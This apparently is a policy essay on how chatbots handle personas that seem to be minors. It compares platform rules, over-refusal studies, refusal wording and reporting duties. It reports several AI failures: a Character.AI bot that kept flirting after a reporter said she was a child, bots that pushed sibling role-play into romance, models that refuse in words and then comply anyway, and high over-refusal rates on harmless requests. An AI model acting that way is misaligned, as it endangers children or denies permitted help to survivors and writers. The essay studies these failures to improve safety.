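A company whose characters already plead with users could test the effect by removing the pleas for a randomly chosen half of its adult users and comparing the two groups' spending, late-night use and loneliness after six months. This design avoids giving isolated people a companion designed to make them feel guilty just to see how badly it affects them, which would be wrong. If the group without pleas did better, the company could remove the pleas for everyone.

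## Should a model refuse, redirect or maintain the persona?

Four positions cover most of the disagreement about personas that appear to be minors. Two come from companies that have written rules for such personas. The other two come from organisations concerned with AI testing and with young users, so applying them to personas takes some interpretation.

### Four positions

JanitorAI, a role-play platform for adults, bans characters under 18 in its *Minor Related Content* rules (last updated June 2026), even when a bot's creator intends it to be wholesome. Users may not play a minor either. A child may exist only in the background, such as a daughter mentioned in one line of the description, and creators may not let users interact with her. The company says it wants to protect minors and keep the platform adults-only. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) instead asks for under-18s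 to be kept off AI companions, which would still leave adults free to talk to a child persona.

Anthropic bans sexual content about minors and romance between a minor and an adult, but does not restrict most other child characters. Some role-play apps take the same approach. Storychat, for example, accepts users from the age of 13 in most countries and welcomes mature themes in adults' stories, but bans all sexual content involving minors, including fictional minors.

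A third position would make access depend on the user's purpose. The Internet Watch Foundation supported something like this when it welcomed Britain's planned legal defence for authorised testers of AI models. Anthropic runs comparable schemes that let approved applicants in cybersecurity and the life sciences use its models with adjusted safeguards. Neither organisation proposed this for child personas, but a police college that trains interviewers would be an obvious applicant.

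The fourth position is that companies should do little beyond what the law requires. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, comes closest to defending it. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, advises legislators against content restrictions, bans for all minors and age checks for every user. It proposes that parents set a "child flag" on a device and that apps with age-restricted content be required to check for it. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) adds that bans block legitimate uses and often end up regulating general chatbots too. Both publications are about young users, and neither defends sexual role-play with a child persona. If their approach were applied to personas, companies would obey the criminal law and leave other choices to users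 and parents.

| Request | No minor personas | No sexual or romantic content | Access by purpose | Legal minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sexual scene with a 14-year-old character | No | No | Only in authorised tests | Depends on the country |
| An adventure with a 10-year-old hero | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A simulated abuse victim for interview training | No | Yes, if nothing sexualises the child | Verified trainers only | Yes |
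| A date with a character of no stated age | No, until the creator makes the character clearly adult | Yes, unless something suggests a minor | Same as the previous column | Yes |

Outside authorised tests, only the legal minimum would allow the sexual scene, and only where the law permits it in text. The other three positions disagree about everything else in the table. JanitorAI's rule makes sense if a platform can't stop innocent scenes from turning sexual, a serious worry on a site that permits sexual role-play. It makes less sense for a general chatbot that bans explicit scenes for everyone. Access by purpose depends on a platform being able to tell a police trainer from someone pretending to be one.

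For a general chatbot, the best default is to ban sexual and romantic content and allow other uses, with verification for the few exercises that need a simulated victim of sexual abuse. An adults-only role-play site has good reason to be stricter, but even under a total ban, the model must still handle conversations that may break it. Noé Campo, who runs a small companion app in Paris, lists all its characters as over 18. He told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, that his moderation tool had still flagged one conversation as possible child sexual abuse material, though the newsroom did not verify this.

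### When refusing makes things worse

A model should refuse a sexual request about a child, but one that refuses whenever a message mentions both a child and abuse will also turn away survivors and novelists. If a 13-year-old tells a chatbot what her uncle does to her, and it replies that it can't discuss sexual content involving minors, she may not try telling anyone else.

Current models seldom refuse harmless requests on older tests, but refuse them much more often on harder ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the requests in XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. In FalseReject, a newer and more difficult set, they refused between 15.2% and 45.2%. Neither set tests role-play with child characters, so we don't know how often models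 would refuse a novelist's requests. The figures also leave out filters that block a message before the model answers or remove its reply afterwards.

A model that rarely over-refuses can still have safety problems. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported very little over-refusal in the areas it tested, but room for improvement in some areas of child safety. A company therefore has to measure both over-refusal and safety on the same kinds of scene.

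Explaining a refusal helps only up to a point. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a series of 18 answers to factual questions. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they recognised the false answers as less accurate. An explanation made occasional refusals more acceptable, but not frequent ones. People who want a story may react differently from people who want a fact, but if a platform constantly interrupts harmless fiction, better explanations probably won't satisfy its users.

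Some of those users will leave. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) found Reddit threads full of teenagers looking for alternatives after Character.AI barred them from open-ended chats. "You don't eliminate demand," said Cristina López G., who co-wrote the Graphika report. Small developers went to those threads to recruit the teenagers. Minh Luong, a London developer, said he got his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. He said most chats on his platform were romantic or sexual role-play and its users were fairly young, but the platform did not collect their ages. Many such services require no proof of age beyond a ticked box.

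This is good evidence that users move, but it doesn't show how many. The newsroom interviewed four developers and read forum posts. The teenagers had lost access because of their age, not because a model refused a particular scene. Kieserman and colleagues also warn that heavy restrictions could send users to less regulated platforms, but they inferred this from users' complaints and did not track anyone who left.

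The risk of losing users to worse services is a strong reason to avoid over-refusal. A 15-year-old who can't continue her adventure story may end up on a site full of characters built around coercion and self-harm. That risk is a poor reason to offer sexual scenes with child personas, because a company that did so would itself be one of those worse services.

### Redirection that changes nothing

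A model can appear to redirect a user and still produce the same content. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026), which tests whether models recommend suitable entertainment to young people, has a separate category for replies that begin with a refusal and then make the recommendations anyway. Similarly, a model in a role-play can add a sentence of concern and then continue the scene. Testers should therefore judge a reply by what it contains and disregard any stated refusal or concern.

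Changing a character's age is another redirection that leaves the content the same. If a model stops a romance because the character is 15, then resumes it when the user says she is really 18, only her stated age has changed, and she is still the same girl in the same classroom. Switching from dialogue to narration also fails if the narrator goes on to describe the same sexual scene.

Among role-play platforms, JanitorAI allows an adult version of a fictional minor only if the character's appearance, history and circumstances are all convincingly adult. Storychat bans "aged-up" characters in sexual content altogether. Isekai Zero also prohibits stories in which someone pursues a minor while waiting for them to turn 18.

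JanitorAI's rule is fairer to writers, since a schoolboy hero can reasonably return as a 40-year-old widower who falls in love again. Storychat's is easier to enforce. Neither rule should allow a scene to resume after it has stopped because a character seemed to be a minor. At that point the user wants the new age in order to continue with the same character, so the model should decline the change.

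### Characters that drift

Maintaining a persona can fail even when the user wants nothing sexual. One young person in Blake and colleagues' study mostly played siblings on Character.AI, and complained that the bots kept trying to turn the story into a romance by insisting that the user's character was adopted. The researchers suspected that training or the platform's instructions had biased the model towards romance. Young users also complained that bots forgot things in long role-plays, and a bot that forgets a character is 14 may write her into a love scene.

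Small error rates add up in long conversations. If a model made an error in one reply out of a thousand, the chance of at least one error in 500 replies would be about 39%, assuming the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a model continues from the existing text, and one flirtatious line makes another more likely. The model therefore has to compare the scene with its limits throughout the conversation, and most carefully just after an error.

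A model can also stay in character when it should stop. Fortune (2025) describes a Character.AI bot, modelled on a convicted sex offender, that kept flirting after a reporter told it she was a child. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests how well models keep to a role, includes more sensible instructions for a fantasy villain. The villain stays in character during ordinary fictional conflict, but the model must calm things down at once if the player gives a safeword, asks to stop, mentions being under 18 or shows real distress. The model fails the test if the villain mocks the request or treats the safeword as a weakness to exploit. Childlike and needy personas should follow the same rule.

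### A decision order

A model can avoid many of these failures by checking five things in a fixed order:

1. Sexual or romantic content with any credible sign of a minor. The model stops the scene, whatever the user's age, job or reason.
2. A real, identifiable child. The model does not imitate the child for strangers or for an audience, but relatives may use a private, non-sexual persona.
3. A minor user. The model keeps romance and sexual content out of the conversation, whatever the persona's age, and continues the rest of the story.
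4. Purpose and setting. The model considers what the user will do with the text and how much detail that requires.
5. Signs of dependence or disclosure. The model loosens or drops the persona and talks to the user directly.

Purpose comes fourth because users can easily lie about it. A claim to be a therapist or a novelist should never permit a sexual scene with a child, so the model checks for one before it considers the claim. An emergency overrides the order because a user in immediate danger needs help before the model considers the character's age. The model should also repeat all five checks whenever the scene changes, since a persona of someone's nephew that passed them earlier may now fail the first.

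A sign is credible if it leaves serious doubt about whether the character is an adult. Having a form teacher or a babysitter would count, but short stature or a disability would not. The romantic part of the first rule needs care because first crushes are common in fiction. A model can narrate a shy friendship between two 13-year-olds that ends with them holding hands, but it should not play either of them as the romantic partner of an adult user.

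For younger users, OpenAI's principles are a useful guide to tone. Under them, the model should put teenagers' safety first, without talking down to them or treating them as adults. If a 15-year-old's dragon story turns romantic, the model should tell her plainly that the romance has to stop, then continue the story without it.

The fourth check is needed because a child's voice can be useful or dangerous. Arif and colleagues told the model in their safety test to write one to three sentences at a time, to sound curious or embarrassed where appropriate, and never to sound like an adult. The same messages could help an adult pose as a child online. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle child-safety risks, gives a high risk rating to any script that someone could copy and paste to harm a real child. It also marks a model down for helping a suspicious user sound natural. When the purpose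 is unclear, the model can ask where the text will go. It can write dialogue for a manuscript, but it should not write messages for someone who will believe a child wrote them.

### Six cases

A novelist wants to hear how her 12-year-old narrator would describe moving into a hostel with her mother. The model can play the girl. It doesn't need proof that the user is a novelist, because the scene would be harmless whoever asked for it. If the girl's stepfather abuses her in a later chapter, the model should stop speaking as her for that part and help in narration, without sexual detail. It can still write the silence at breakfast the next day, or the teacher who notices that something is wrong.

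Another user has spent a week on a romance with a character called Ash, who has no stated age, when Ash mentions turning 16 last month. The model should stop the romance there and refuse any new age for Ash. It shouldn't accuse the user, because the user may have had no idea and the model may have invented the birthday itself. It can offer to continue the story with Ash as a friend, or to start a different romance with a character who is plainly an adult. But if a surgeon with two grown-up sons says she is 16, the model can correct the obvious mistake, because everything else about her was already adult.

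A counsellor practising with a persona of a suicidal teenager needs it to stay realistic. The model should maintain the persona, leave out details of suicide methods and, when the exercise ends, drop the character and discuss how it went. On a general chatbot, a user who claims to be a counsellor could be a teenager describing his own life. If the user's messages start to sound personal, the model should pause the exercise and ask him directly whether he is thinking about suicide. A training service whose supervisors know the trainees can keep such interruptions to a minimum.

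A father asks the model to speak as his daughter, who died in an accident at nine. She was a real child, but he is her parent and the conversation is private, so the model can try it. The model can't check that he is her father, but a stranger who lied about this would get only an invented conversation that nobody else sees. If he asks her whether the accident was his fault, the model should step out of the role, because it can't know what she would have said and either answer could hurt him badly. When he wants to end the conversation, the model should let him go without protest. If he comes every night and has stopped seeing friends, it should gently point this out and encourage him to talk to someone who knew her.

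Ending such a persona overnight could also do harm. When Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors, Meetali Jain, a lawyer for families suing it, told Fortune that the company had not addressed the possible psychological impact of suddenly disabling access. A bereaved parent might feel a sudden loss of access at least as strongly, so a platform that retires these personas should give notice and let the parent say goodbye.

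The case of a childlike character said to be centuries old is simpler. JanitorAI's rule is to ignore the stated age and judge the character by the impression the rest of the description gives. If the character seems to be about six, the model can play him in a family adventure but never in a romance. An old wizard who is short and cheerful would still count as an adult under this rule.

In the last case, a user wants a romance with Marta, a 32-year-old woman with an intellectual disability who works in a bakery and lives with help from a support worker. A model that treated her as a child would insult disabled adults, many of whom have partners. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires governments to end discrimination in marriage and relationships, and a rule against disabled characters falling in love would repeat that discrimination in fiction.

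JanitorAI's rules could produce that result because they treat any character without "full adult cognition, autonomy, and decision-making ability" as a minor. The company wrote this for characters who mentally return to childhood, and it makes sense for them, but a moderator who read it literally could remove Marta.

The model should base its decision on what happens in the scene. It can continue a romance in which Marta knows what she wants, can say no and has a life apart from her partner, and it should treat physical intimacy as it would for any other adult character. It should stop a sexual scene that depends on her not understanding what is happening or presents her as a child in an adult's body. Some cases will still be hard, because a realistic Marta might understand some things and not others. Writers with intellectual disabilities could help companies decide where to draw the line.

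### How to word a refusal

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified the responses of 16 models to 200 harmful requests. About 70% of the refusals gave an ethical reason, implying that the user had asked for something wrong, while only 6% cited the model's own rules. Refusals of sexual and violent requests were the most direct and the least likely to offer a safe alternative. Some included advice on where to get help with an attraction to children or thoughts of hurting people, based on a single request. The researchers think this may provoke users into arguing, but they did not test users' reactions.

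In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate different kinds of reply to requests that could be innocent or malicious. Giving general information without usable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But people liked full compliance best even when the researchers had given them a malicious motive, so users' preferences are a bad guide to whether a model should refuse.

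Replying with general information suits a survivor's memoir, where the model can help with everything except sexual detail, but not a sexual scene with a child persona. Zheng and colleagues' version of this reply seems cooperative and contains no open refusal, so the user might think the scene is continuing and try again.

A good refusal takes two or three sentences and needs no apology or lecture. The model should drop the character's voice, since a user may treat a 16-year-old character's "no" as part of the plot and try to persuade her. It should then say what it is stopping and why, and offer one specific alternative. In Ash's case, it could write: "I'm stepping out of the story. Ash is 16, so I'm ending the romance. I can continue the mystery with Ash as your friend, if you'd like."

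If the user objects, the model should not repeat its message word for word. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that such repetition led users to either escalate or give up. The model can acknowledge that losing a long story is annoying and repeat the offer in different words, without reopening the decision.

### When to offer help, end the chat or report it

Referring users to help services is useful when they have revealed something about themselves. If someone says they are afraid of what they might do to a child, the model should tell them about a confidential service such as Stop It Now, which the Lucy Faithfull Foundation runs in Britain. If someone plainly asks for sexual content about a child, the model should also mention such a service, using neutral language and without diagnosing the user. A user who has just learned Ash's age does not need a referral.

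The best evidence comes from a chatbot that appeared when people in Britain used banned search terms on the pornography site Pornhub. It warned them that they were looking for something illegal and told them about Stop It Now. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) counted 2.8 million displays between March 2022 and August 2023, which led to 1,656 requests for more information and 490 click-throughs. That is about one request per 1,700 displays, although one person could trigger many displays. The IWF reports that most sessions with a warning did not appear to include another search for sexual images of children, but some of those people may have searched elsewhere. Still, a short message takes almost no effort to show, and hundreds of people contacted the service.

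A model should end the session if the user keeps asking for sexual content about a child after two clear refusals, because further argument only gives the user more chances to get it to comply. It shouldn't end a session because someone has disclosed abuse or is in distress. In that case, it should drop the persona and continue the conversation, give the user a helpline number, and encourage them to tell an adult they trust.

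Reporting should depend on danger to real children. Anthropic says it reports abuse material, activity that helps people produce or spread it, and situations in which a minor may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse or exploitation. A user who uploads an abuse image or describes plans to abuse a child he looks after clearly meets these criteria, while a novelist's chapter does not. For invented text that falls between these cases, the platform can close the account without telling the police, unless local law requires a report. The model should only flag the conversation, and a trained person should read enough of it to decide whether to report it.

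### What the platform has to do

A model has little information beyond the conversation. It can't inspect an identity document, contact a dead child's family or find out how many other users have talked to Ash.

| Task | Model | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| The user's age | Responds to what the user reveals | Estimates or verifies it and tells the model |
| The persona's age | Judges it during the conversation | Reviews pictures, descriptions and complaints |
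| Real children | Declines to imitate them for strangers | Takes reports from families and checks consent before publication |
| Professional training | Keeps to the limits set for the account | Verifies the organisation |
| Danger to a real child | Flags the conversation and gives immediate advice | Has a person review it and reports it if necessary |

Anthropic tells businesses that use its models that they are best placed to handle the risks of their own products, because they control the design and know their users. It recommends free templates for small companies setting up a child-safety programme, and tools that detect known abuse images. This is a fair division of work, but it also suits Anthropic, which knows more than any small startup about how its models fail. Model developers should therefore give platforms test results for long role-plays as well as advice.

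The platform's written instructions can also affect how safely the model responds. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on its own website in September 2026, the safety instructions there improved the model's handling of harmful requests in both single messages and longer conversations. A companion app that told the same model only to be affectionate would lack that protection. Platforms also have to write the messages that appear when a filter blocks something, because the model can't explain those refusals.

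Many platforms do much less than this. The Australian regulator eSafety found serious gaps in basic safeguards for children at all four companion services it questioned. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) proposes that Congress impose a duty of care on developers and platforms, including child-safety tests before release, with the results made public. The proposal focuses on young users, but the tests should also cover adult accounts and personas that appear to be minors.

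JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) advises Virginia's legislators to regulate design features rather than content. That approach works well for chatbots' pleas for users to stay, memory and weak age checks. It can't replace a rule on sexual content about minors, because an app with no manipulative features could still produce such content.

Platforms must also be honest about who can read a conversation. Campo's app told users that their chats were encrypted and stayed between them and their companion, but he was reading them on his laptop.
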